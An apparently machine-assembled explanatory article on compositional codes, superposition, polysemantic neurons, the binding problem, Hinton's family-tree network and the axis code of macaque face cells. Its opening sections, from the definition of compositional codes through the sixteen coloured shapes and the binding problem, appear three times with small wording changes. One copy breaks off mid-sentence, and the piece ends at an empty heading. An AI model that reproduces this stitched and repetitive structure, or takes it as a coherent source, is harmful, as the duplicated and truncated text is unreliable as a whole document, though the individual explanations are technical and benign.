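# Compositional codes in neural networks: neurons that track attributes shared by unrelated inputs

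## What is a compositional code, and how does it differ from superposition?

A compositional code, or factorized code, represents things by combining separate, reusable parts, one for each attribute. A neural network with such a code for pictures of coloured shapes has one part for red and another for square, and it represents a red square by switching on both. The alternative is a separate unit for every kind of thing, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have compared such schemes since the 1980s. The comparison has become pressing in interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network do, because a unit that tracks one attribute fires on inputs that have little else in common.

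An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs a number called its activation. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. A direction in this vector space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction. An input with several features then produces the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x measures how strongly that feature is present.

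Here, a "feature" is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to any. An attribute, such as "red" or "has wheels", is a property that inputs of different categories can share, whether or not any network represents it. A surface category is the label an observer gives the whole input, such as "zebra" or "pedestrian crossing".

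Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires strongly on inputs that seem unrelated. Some neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. The term doesn't specify why this happens. The best-known candidate explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so some neurons have to help represent several features. Another possible cause is that the neuron tracks an attribute the inputs share, and a small example shows how the two differ.

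### Sixteen coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares four codes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. The example uses sixteen objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. In all four codes, every neuron is either on or off. Olah judges each code partly by which sets of objects a neuron in the next layer could pick out with a weighted sum and a threshold. The sixteen objects form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets, any of which the neuron might have to pick out, and simple combinatorics gives the number it can pick out under each code.

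| Code | Neurons | Neurons on for one object | Sets a later neuron can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 (all) |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 6,902 |
| Mixed (a six-neuron version) | 6 | 4 to 6 | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 |

In the local code each object has its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe this as the most straightforward scheme, easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. It is also the most flexible to read from. A later neuron gives weight 1 to the objects it should fire for and 0 to the rest, so it can select even an odd set such as red circles and blue squares without red squares or blue circles. The price is that nothing carries over. Whatever the later neuron learns about red squares sits in one weight, and the weight for red triangles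 has to start from scratch. (A linear probe for "red" would still succeed on this code, although the code has no red neuron, which is a trap for probing studies.)

The compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so the input to a later neuron is now always a colour weight plus a shape weight. The later neuron can select everything red, everything square, or, with a threshold so high that both the red and square neurons must be on, only the red square. It cannot select the odd set above, because red plus circle and blue plus square would both have to exceed the threshold while neither red plus square nor blue plus circle did, and the two pairs of sums have the same total. In exchange, the code generalises, because a weight learned for red applies to every red object, including ones not seen in training. If the right response really is a colour part plus a shape part,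 seven well-chosen objects determine it for all sixteen, whereas the local code needs all sixteen.

Real networks show something like this. Olah's classic example is the 2013 discovery that word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, have directions for properties such as gender and plural. In images, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, took a vision network's vector for a pink ball, subtracted the vector for a ball and added the one for an elephant. The result was close to the vector for a pink elephant, as expected if "pink" has the same direction whatever the object. They present this as a local example. They also tested the related claim that the vector for a picture of two things is roughly the sum of the vectors for each. In ten cases, they found the effect in the network's representation (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the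 raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

Klindt and colleagues call this additivity "superposition", following Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of a conjunction is the sum of the representations of its parts. This can be confusing because Elhage and colleagues use the same word for representing more features than there are dimensions. Thorpe's eight-neuron code is superposed in Smolensky's sense, since its representation of a red square is the sum of those for red and square. But it has only eight features in eight dimensions, so it is not superposed in Elhage and colleagues' sense, which is the one used from here on.

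The dense code needs only four neurons, because four binary neurons can form sixteen patterns. Each object gets one pattern, and if the assignment is arbitrary, the pattern for a red square has nothing to do with the pattern for a red circle. Olah observes that a linear readout generally cannot recover most colours or shapes from such a code. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns for the four red objects, only 88, about 5 per cent, let one threshold neuron separate red from everything else. The code also does not generalise, because an unfamiliar pattern gives no information about the object's colour.

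A code is dense in the damaging sense when its patterns are assigned without regard to the attributes. The number of neurons alone does not determine this. Two neurons for colour and two for shape also yield sixteen patterns, but a later neuron can again read out each single colour and each single shape.

Thorpe's remaining code mixes the strategies. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but no neuron is used for both. In Olah's notation, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. In a six-neuron version, green is A and B, red is B and C, blue is A and C, and black is all three, while D, E and F encode the shapes in the same way. Each colour neuron is on for three of the four colours, so it looks polysemantic on its own. Yet A + B − 2C equals 2 for green and is never above 0 for the other colours. Olah therefore prefers to treat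 directions like this one, rather than single neurons, as the features here. For one object at a time, this code works as well as the eight-neuron one. A later neuron can select the same 6,902 sets, and what it learns about green still carries over to new green shapes. But green and red together switch on A, B and C, so the code cannot distinguish them from black.

### The binding problem

The purely compositional code also cannot distinguish some scenes with two objects. A red circle beside a blue square activates the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square beside a blue circle. The code represents which attributes are present but not which belong together, which neuroscientists and psychologists call the binding problem. Of the 120 possible pairs of different objects, 72 differ in both colour and shape, and each of those has the same activation pattern as one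 other pair.

The local code doesn't have this problem, because each object in the scene switches on its own neuron. The problem is worst in the dense code. If the red square is 0110 and the blue circle is 1001, the two together give 1111, which is the pattern for some third object. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) uses an older term, the "superposition catastrophe", for such ambiguous blends.

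## What is a compositional code, and how does it differ from superposition?

A compositional code, or factorized code, represents things by combining separate, reusable parts, one for each attribute. A neural network with such a code for pictures of coloured shapes has one part for red and another for square, and it represents a red square by switching on both. A network could instead have a separate unit for every kind of thing, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have compared such schemes since the 1980s. The comparison matters in interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network do, because a unit that tracks one attribute fires on inputs that have little else in common.

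An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. A direction in the space of these vectors is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. An input with several features is then represented by the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x measures how strongly that feature is present.

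"Feature" here means a property of the input that the network itself represents. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to any. An attribute, such as "red" or "has wheels", is a property that inputs of different categories can share, whether or not any network represents it. A surface category is the label an observer gives the whole input, such as "zebra" or "pedestrian crossing".

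Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires strongly on inputs that seem unrelated. Some neurons in vision models, for instance, respond to both poetry and dice. The best-known possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so some neurons have to respond to several features. Another possible cause is that the neuron tracks an attribute the inputs share.

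### Sixteen coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, uses coloured shapes to compare four codes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. In all four, each neuron is either on or off. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of objects for which a neuron in the next layer might have to fire. Olah judges each code partly by which of these sets such a neuron could pick out with a weighted sum and a threshold. Simple combinatorics gives the number of such sets for each code.

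| Code | Neurons | Neurons on for one object | Sets a later neuron can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 (all) |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 6,902 |
| Mixed (a six-neuron version) | 6 | 4 to 6 | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 |

In the local code each object has its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe this as the most straightforward scheme, easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. It is also the most flexible to read from. A later neuron gives weight 1 to the objects it should fire for and 0 to the rest, so it can select even an odd set such as red circles and blue squares without red squares or blue circles. The price is that nothing carries over. Whatever the later neuron learns about red squares sits in one weight, and the weight for red triangles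 has to start from scratch. (A linear probe for "red" would still succeed on this code, although the code has no red neuron, which is a trap for probing studies.)

The compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so the input to a later neuron is always a colour weight plus a shape weight. The later neuron can select everything red, everything square, or, with a threshold high enough that both neurons must be on, the red square alone. It cannot select the odd set above, because red plus circle and blue plus square would both have to exceed the threshold while red plus square and blue plus circle did not, and the two pairs of sums have the same total. But the code generalises, because the weight for red applies to every red object, including those absent from training. If the correct response is a colour part plus a shape part, the responses to seven well-chosen objects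 determine the responses to all sixteen, whereas the local code requires training on all sixteen.

Real networks show something of this kind. Olah's classic example is the 2013 finding that word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, have directions for properties such as gender and plural. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues give an example for images in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They took a vision network's vector for a pink ball, subtracted the vector for a ball and added the vector for an elephant. The result approximated the vector for a pink elephant, as expected if "pink" has a direction that does not depend on what is pink. They present this as a local example. They also tested the related claim that the vector for a picture of two things is roughly the sum of the vectors for each. Across ten cases, they found the effect in the network's representation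 (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

Klindt and colleagues call this additivity "superposition", following Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of a conjunction is the sum of the representations of its parts. This can cause confusion, because most interpretability researchers use the word as Elhage and colleagues do, to mean representing more features than there are dimensions. Thorpe's eight-neuron code is superposed in Smolensky's sense, since it represents a red square as red plus square, but not in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, since it has eight features in eight dimensions.

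The dense code needs only four neurons, because four binary neurons can form sixteen patterns. Each object gets one pattern, and if the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, the pattern for a red square is unrelated to the pattern for a red circle. Olah observes that a linear readout generally cannot recover most colours or shapes from such a code. Indeed, of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns for the four red objects, only 88, about 5 per cent, let one threshold neuron separate red from everything else. The code also does not generalise, because an unfamiliar pattern gives no information about the object's colour.

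A code is dense in the damaging sense when it assigns patterns without regard to the attributes, not simply when it uses few neurons. Two neurons for colour and two for shape also yield sixteen patterns, but a later neuron can still read out any single colour or shape.

Thorpe's remaining code mixes the strategies. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but no neuron codes for both colour and shape. In Olah's notation, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. A six-neuron version could use B and C for red, A and C for blue, and all three for black, with D, E and F coding for shapes in the same way. Each colour neuron is then on for three of the four colours and looks polysemantic when studied alone. Yet the combination A + B − 2C equals 2 for green and never rises above 0 for the other colours. For this reason, Olah finds it more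 natural to treat directions as the features here. With one object at a time, this code distinguishes everything the eight-neuron code does, and a later neuron's learned response to green still carries over to new green shapes. But when green and red occur together, they switch on A, B and C, which is also the pattern for black, so the code cannot tell the two cases apart.

### The binding problem

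Even the purely compositional code can be ambiguous when a scene contains two objects. A red circle beside a blue square activates the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square beside a blue circle. The code represents which attributes are present but not which belong together. Neuroscientists and psychologists call this the binding problem. Of the 120 possible pairs of different objects, 72 differ in both colour and shape, and each of those has the same activation pattern as one other pair.

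The local code can represent several objects at once without ambiguity, since each object switches on its own neuron. The dense code is the most ambiguous. If the red square is 0110 and the blue circle is 1001, the two together give 1111, which is the pattern of some third object. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) uses an older term for such ambiguous blends, the "superposition catastrophe", and argues that they explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective, because selective neurons let short-term memory hold several words, objects or faces at once.

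Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use information theory to express the difference. They describe a scene by a feature code F, which lists the features present, and an object code O, which lists the objects. O determines F, but different object codes can share the same F. The binding information in a representation Z is the mutual information I(O; Z), the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about which objects are there. Subtracting I(F; Z) leaves the part that features alone do not explain. For two different objects drawn at random from Thorpe's sixteen, the uncertainty is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. A perfect list of the attributes removes all but 0.6 bits, which is the remaining uncertainty about how those attributes combine into objects.

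They then measured binding information (which attributes go together) in vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. In a multi-object scene, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held almost all of it. A network can therefore lose much of this information in its summary vector but keep it in its patch vectors, where position helps to tell the objects apart.

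Models that handle both images and text make the mistakes one would expect of a compositional code. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*

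## What is a compositional code, and how does it differ from superposition?

A compositional code, or factorized code, represents things by combining separate, reusable parts, one for each attribute. A neural network with such a code for pictures of coloured shapes has one part for red and another for square, and it represents a red square by switching on both. An alternative is to have a separate unit for every kind of thing, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have compared such schemes since the 1980s. The comparison matters in interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network do, because a unit that tracks one attribute fires on inputs that have little else in common.

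An artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function and outputs a single number, its activation. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. A direction in the space of these vectors is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction. An input with several features then produces the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x measures how strongly that feature is present.

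In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers haven't agreed on a stricter definition; Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to any. An attribute is a property that inputs of different categories can share, such as "red" or "has wheels", whether or not any network represents it. A surface category is the label an observer gives the whole input, such as "zebra" or "pedestrian crossing".

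Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires strongly on inputs that seem unrelated. For instance, some neurons in vision models respond to both poetry and dice. The term doesn't specify what causes this behavior. The best-known possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so some neurons have to help represent several features. Another possible cause is that the neuron tracks an attribute the inputs share, which the network reuses to represent each of them.

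### Sixteen coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, uses coloured shapes to compare four codes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. There are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen objects, and every neuron is either on or off. Olah judges each code partly by which sets of objects a neuron in the next layer could pick out with a weighted sum and a threshold. Sixteen objects can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different sets, and simple combinatorics gives the number that such a neuron could pick out under each code.

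| Code | Neurons | Neurons on for one object | Sets a later neuron can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 (all) |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 6,902 |
| Mixed (a six-neuron version) | 6 | 4 to 6 | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 |

In the local code each object has its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, describe this as the most straightforward scheme, easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. It is also the most flexible to read from. A later neuron gives weight 1 to the objects it should fire for and 0 to the rest, so it can select even an odd set such as red circles and blue squares without red squares or blue circles. The price is that nothing carries over. Whatever the later neuron learns about red squares sits in one weight, and the weight for red triangles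 has to start from scratch. (A linear probe for "red" would still succeed on this code, although the code has no red neuron, which is a trap for probing studies.)

The compositional code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, so the input to a later neuron is a colour weight plus a shape weight. The later neuron can select everything red, everything square, or, with a threshold so high that both neurons must be on, the red square alone. It cannot select the odd set above. The sums for red circle and blue square would both have to exceed the threshold while those for red square and blue circle did not, but the two pairs of sums have the same total. The code does generalise, though, because the weight for red applies to every red object, including those absent from training. If the right response is a colour part plus a shape part, seven well-chosen objects are enough to determine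 it for all sixteen, whereas the local code requires all sixteen.

Real networks show something of this kind. Olah's classic example is the 2013 finding that word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, have directions for properties such as gender and plural. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) took a vision network's vector for a pink ball, subtracted the vector for a ball and added the vector for an elephant. The result approximated the vector for a pink elephant, as it should if "pink" has a direction that does not depend on what is pink. They present this as a local example. They also tested the related claim that the vector for a picture of two things is roughly the sum of the vectors for each. Across ten cases, they found the effect in the network's representation (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

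Klindt and colleagues call this additivity "superposition", following Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of a conjunction is the sum of the representations of its parts. This can be confusing because most interpretability researchers use the word as Elhage and colleagues do, to mean representing more features than there are dimensions. Thorpe's eight-neuron code is superposed in Smolensky's sense, since red square is red plus square, but not in Elhage and colleagues' sense, since it has eight features in eight dimensions.

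The dense code needs only four neurons, because four binary neurons can form sixteen patterns. Each object gets one pattern, and if the assignment is arbitrary, the pattern for a red square has nothing to do with the pattern for a red circle. Olah observes that a linear readout generally cannot recover most colours or shapes from such a code. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four patterns for the four red objects, only 88, about 5 per cent, let one threshold neuron separate red from everything else. The code also does not generalise, because an unfamiliar pattern gives no information about the object's colour.

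A code is dense in the damaging sense when its patterns are assigned without regard to the attributes, not simply because it uses few neurons. Two neurons for colour and two for shape also yield sixteen patterns, but a later neuron can still read out each single colour and each single shape.

Thorpe's remaining code combines composition and superposition. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, but no neuron represents both. In Olah's notation, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. A six-neuron version could represent green with A and B, red with B and C, blue with A and C, and black with all three, and use D, E and F in the same way for shapes. Each colour neuron is then on for three of the four colours, so it looks polysemantic on its own. Yet A + B − 2C equals 2 for green and is never above 0 for the other colours, which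 is why Olah finds it more natural to treat directions as the features here. For one object at a time, this code preserves as much information as the eight-neuron code, and what a later neuron learns about green still carries over to new green shapes. But when green and red occur together, they switch on A, B and C, which is also the pattern for black.

### The binding problem

Even the purely compositional code can't distinguish some scenes with two objects. A red circle beside a blue square activates the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square beside a blue circle. The code represents which attributes are present but not which belong together, which neuroscientists and psychologists call the binding problem. In 72 of the 120 possible pairs of different objects, the objects differ in both colour and shape, and each of these pairs produces the same activation pattern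 as one other pair.

The local code avoids this ambiguity because each object in the scene activates its own neuron. The dense code is the most ambiguous. If the red square is 0110 and the blue circle is 1001, the two together give 1111, which is the pattern of a third object. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) uses an older term, the "superposition catastrophe", for such ambiguous blends. It argues that they help to explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective, because selective neurons let short-term memory hold several words, objects or faces at once.

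Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the difference in terms of information theory in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They describe a scene by a feature code F, which lists the features present, and an object code O, which lists the objects. O determines F, but different sets of objects can share the same F. The binding information in a representation Z is the mutual information I(O; Z), the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. Subtracting I(F; Z) leaves the part that features alone do not explain. For two different objects drawn at random from Thorpe's sixteen, the uncertainty is log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. A perfect list of the attributes removes all but 0.6 bits, which is the binding problem in this example.

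They then measured binding information in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole image. In a multi-object scene, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held almost all of it. Information about which attributes go together can therefore be incomplete in one part of a network but nearly complete in another.

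Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, make the mistakes one would expect of a compositional code. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where a model may report a yellow X that is not there. To look for the cause, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, showed the model Qwen2.5-VL one coloured shape at a time and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair of objects. In an ideal conjunction code, which has a separate representation for each combination of attributes, a red square is no closer to a red circle than to a blue circle. In an ideal compositional code, objects that share one attribute are moderately similar. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional ideal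 and at 0.63 with the conjunction ideal. In a search task, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared an attribute with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which shared parts give flexibility but interfere when the model has to process several objects at once.

Networks have ways around the binding problem. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind attributes through a kind of spatial index that does not depend on the object's content, and they traced binding errors to failures of that index. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to point at objects one at a time, much as people attend to them, and the binding errors disappeared. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a more abstract remedy. A plain sum of a duck vector and a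 capybara vector cannot distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from the reverse. If the network first multiplies the two vectors by different matrices and stores Ax + By, the sum preserves the order. But every feature then needs two directions instead of one, which makes the representation more crowded.

### Competition for the same space

Olah argues that compositional and dense codes are separate, competing strategies, although researchers have long called both "distributed", as if they differed only in how many neurons they use. With m on-off neurons there are 2ᵐ activation patterns (he writes exp(m) and calls it volume). If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can store 2ᵐ items, although a later layer needs a non-linear step to retrieve them. Eight neurons can therefore hold eight freely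 combining features or 256 isolated items, but not both. On this argument, a network gives up some generalisation to get more capacity, or the reverse, although writers often credit distributed representations with both.

Few real attributes combine freely, however, which leaves room for compromise. No object in Thorpe's set is both all red and all blue, so the eight-neuron code uses only 16 of its 256 patterns. Olah describes the unused patterns as holes in which a network can store further features. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, and ten freely combining features would use them all. If at most two features are ever present together, 44 features produce only 991 combinations, so there are enough patterns for all of them. But a later layer may not be able to read the features out. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering vectors that are mostly zeros, gives a stricter condition.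 With at most k of n features active, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to k log(n/k). For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If k is a fixed share of n, as Elhage and colleagues assume, the number of features grows only linearly, but it grows faster when the features are rarer.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and rebuild them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As features became sparse, it began to store more of them in directions that were not perpendicular, so they interfered with one another. A version without the ReLU never did this. The result shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues say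 they do not know how much of it carries over to large networks.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents features as directions and has more features than dimensions. A neuron can be polysemantic when either claim is false, and in 2024 interpretability researchers were discussing three ways this might happen.

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition if the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose one neuron computes "red plus circle" and another computes "red minus circle". The first fires on both red squares and blue circles, but there are only two features in two dimensions, so a change of axes separates them completely. No such change of axes exists under superposition. Rotating features this way may also be useful. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a layer that has to multiply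 two numbers can use neurons that respond to their sum. Such a neuron will seem to have two meanings to an observer who varies one number at a time. Training aligns features with neurons in some cases and not in others.

Features may also not be directions. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, scaling up one layer's activations while keeping their direction the same changed what later layers represented. If features were purely directions, scaling would not have this effect, although this network's fixed normalisation may partly explain the result.

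The last possibility is a code of arbitrary bits, in which the network stores each input under a dense pattern, much as a program stores records in a hash table. Some researchers also call this "compositional" because a few parts produce many patterns, but it is close to the opposite of a compositional code in Olah's sense. The parts of Thorpe's eight-neuron code are attributes such as red and square, which mean the same thing in every object that has them. The parts of a bit code are digits, so a neuron for the third digit would fire on eight of the sixteen objects even if those eight had nothing else in common. Such a neuron is an example of arbitrary mixing rather than reuse. Known examples of bit codes come from proofs about what networks can express in principle, and many rely on weights so extreme that training is unlikely to produce them. A network that has to memorise large amounts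 of patternless data might still learn something similar.

The argument for these three routes did not include a concrete demonstration, in a real model, of polysemantic neurons that arise without superposition, or a clear idea of what such a demonstration would involve. Superposition may well account for much of the polysemanticity that researchers see, but a list of the inputs that activate a neuron cannot establish this, because all of these causes can produce the same list.

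## Why does a neuron that tracks one shared attribute look as if it had several meanings?

A numerical score does no better than a list of inputs if it rests on the same category labels. One such score, the class-selectivity index, starts from a neuron's mean activation for each category and compares the highest of these means with the average of all the others:

index = (highest mean − average of the others) / (highest mean + average of the others)

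A neuron that fires for a single category scores 1, and a neuron that fires equally for every category scores 0.

If each of the sixteen coloured shapes is a category, and a neuron outputs 1 for four of them and 0 for the other twelve, the highest category mean is 1. Three of the remaining fifteen categories also have a mean of 1, so the average of those fifteen is 3/15 = 0.2, and the index is (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2) = 0.67. The neuron gets this score whether the four objects are the red ones or were chosen at random.

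The scores differ when the labels are colours instead of objects. The red neuron has a mean of 1 for red and 0 for every other colour, so its index is 1. A neuron that fires for one object of each colour has a mean of 0.25 for every colour, so its index is 0.

| Objects for which the neuron fires | Index by object | Index by colour | Index by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four red objects | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
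| One object of each colour, each with a different shape | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle, red triangle, blue square, blue star | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |

The index by object is also lower for more general attributes. For a neuron that fires for k of n categories, the formula simplifies to (n − k)/(n + k − 2). A neuron that perfectly tracks an attribute shared by half of the sixteen objects therefore scores only 0.36. Scores are even lower for attributes that cut across categories. If half the photographs in every category show their subject at night, a perfect "night" neuron has the same mean activation for every category and an index of 0.

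Scoring a neuron against the attribute it tracks removes the appearance of several meanings, but the observer needs an independent reason to pick that attribute, because any four objects share at least the property of belonging to the same set of four. Four colours and four shapes give 16 objects and 1,820 possible sets of four. Only eight of those sets consist of a single colour or a single shape, so a neuron that responds to four objects chosen at random matches one of the eight about 0.4 per cent of the time. An observer who looks at the four objects first and then tries attributes such as "warm colours" or "shapes with corners" will find a match much more often.

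### Units for generation and nationality

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, suggests describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, instead of claiming that it means, for example, "old". Each unit then divides all the people into two groups, and a representation is good if these divisions help to express the regularities of the domain. The red neuron and the random neuron both divide the sixteen objects into four and twelve, but only the red neuron's division is useful if the task depends on colour.

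Hinton tested whether training would produce useful divisions that he had not built into the network. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. The network had to learn facts written as triples, such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer). Given a person and a relationship, it had to switch on the output unit for every correct second person. The twelve relationships gave 104 facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Colin as young, English or related to anyone else.

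The 24 input units for people fed into only six hidden units. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so only useful weights stayed large. After 1,500 passes through the training facts, he worked out from the weights what the hidden units did. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. A second tracked generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the same network and points out that these attributes are not explicit in either the input or the output.

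Someone who had only the names would find the generation unit puzzling, because it gives similar activations to Colin, Charlotte, Alfonso and Sophia. They differ in nationality and sex, and only the family trees show that they belong to the same generation. The nationality unit would look unselective. Even if it were fully on for one nationality and fully off for the other, its selectivity index with each person as a category would be only 0.35.

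None of the six units for the first person tracked sex, which is probably the first attribute an observer would check. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship already determines the second person's sex, since an aunt is always female, so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six hidden units for relationships did track the second person's sex. Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to represent the first person's sex. Which attributes get a unit therefore depends on the task, and the attributes that people find obvious can be a poor guide to it.

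The network's performance on the four facts left out of training provides some evidence that it used these attributes to generalise. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights, and it completed all four facts correctly in one run and three in the other. Simple correlations between inputs and outputs would have favoured wrong answers, because the first person in each test had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one. Eight test answers is a small sample, and Hinton gives a clear interpretation for only half of the person units. But he built the domain himself, so we know which attributes the people shared.

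### Faces that share a coordinate

Many attributes come in degrees, so a neuron that tracks one can respond equally to inputs that have it to the same degree but differ in almost every other way. The best-known example is in patches of the macaque brain where cells respond mainly to faces. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) represented faces as points in a high-dimensional space and found that each cell's firing rate was proportional to a face's position along a single axis. They showed 2,000 faces to two monkeys and recorded from 205 neurons, according to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*.

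A later study of familiar faces, *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), writes this axis code as

r = c·f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f is a list of the face's features, c holds the cell's weight for each feature and c₀ is a constant. Some of the features give the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. Others describe the texture of the face independently of its shape.

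Any change in f at right angles to c leaves the response unchanged. Chang and Tsao's space had 50 dimensions, so faces can vary in the other 49 without affecting a given cell. Tsao calls these 49 dimensions the cell's null space in the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017). Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size. Such a cell doesn't respond to a change in lip shape.

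Two faces that produce the same response in the cell can differ almost as much as two faces chosen at random. As a rough calculation, if faces varied equally and independently in all 50 dimensions, the average squared distance between two random faces would be 100 times the variance in one dimension. For two faces at the same position on the cell's axis, it would be 98 times that variance, or 2 per cent less. An observer who sorts the faces by person would therefore see the cell respond strongly to an apparently random assortment of people. The axis might not have an everyday name either, since English has no word for "wide nose and large eyes".

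Tsao said that this result overturned the idea that single face cells code for specific people, and that the team had cracked the code for facial identity. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in their commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, argue that the study does not substantiate the second claim. They also call the one-cell-per-face theory a straw man, because researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent faces. This dispute is mainly about what explains face recognition. The narrower finding, that a single cell responds in proportion to one combination of features, is the part relevant to why a neuron can seem to have several meanings.

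Neurons may also track axes for things other than faces. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex that processes features such as colour, texture and curvature. Their responses change gradually, and roughly linearly, between their most and least activating images. Looking only at the images that activate such a neuron most would miss one end of its axis. The paper also points to "concept axes" with opposite meanings at their two ends in DINO, a vision network that learns without labels, although these belong to the whole population of units and not to single neurons. It is not yet known whether the axes in V4 break down into a small set of parts that many neurons share.

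### Neurons that respond to several people

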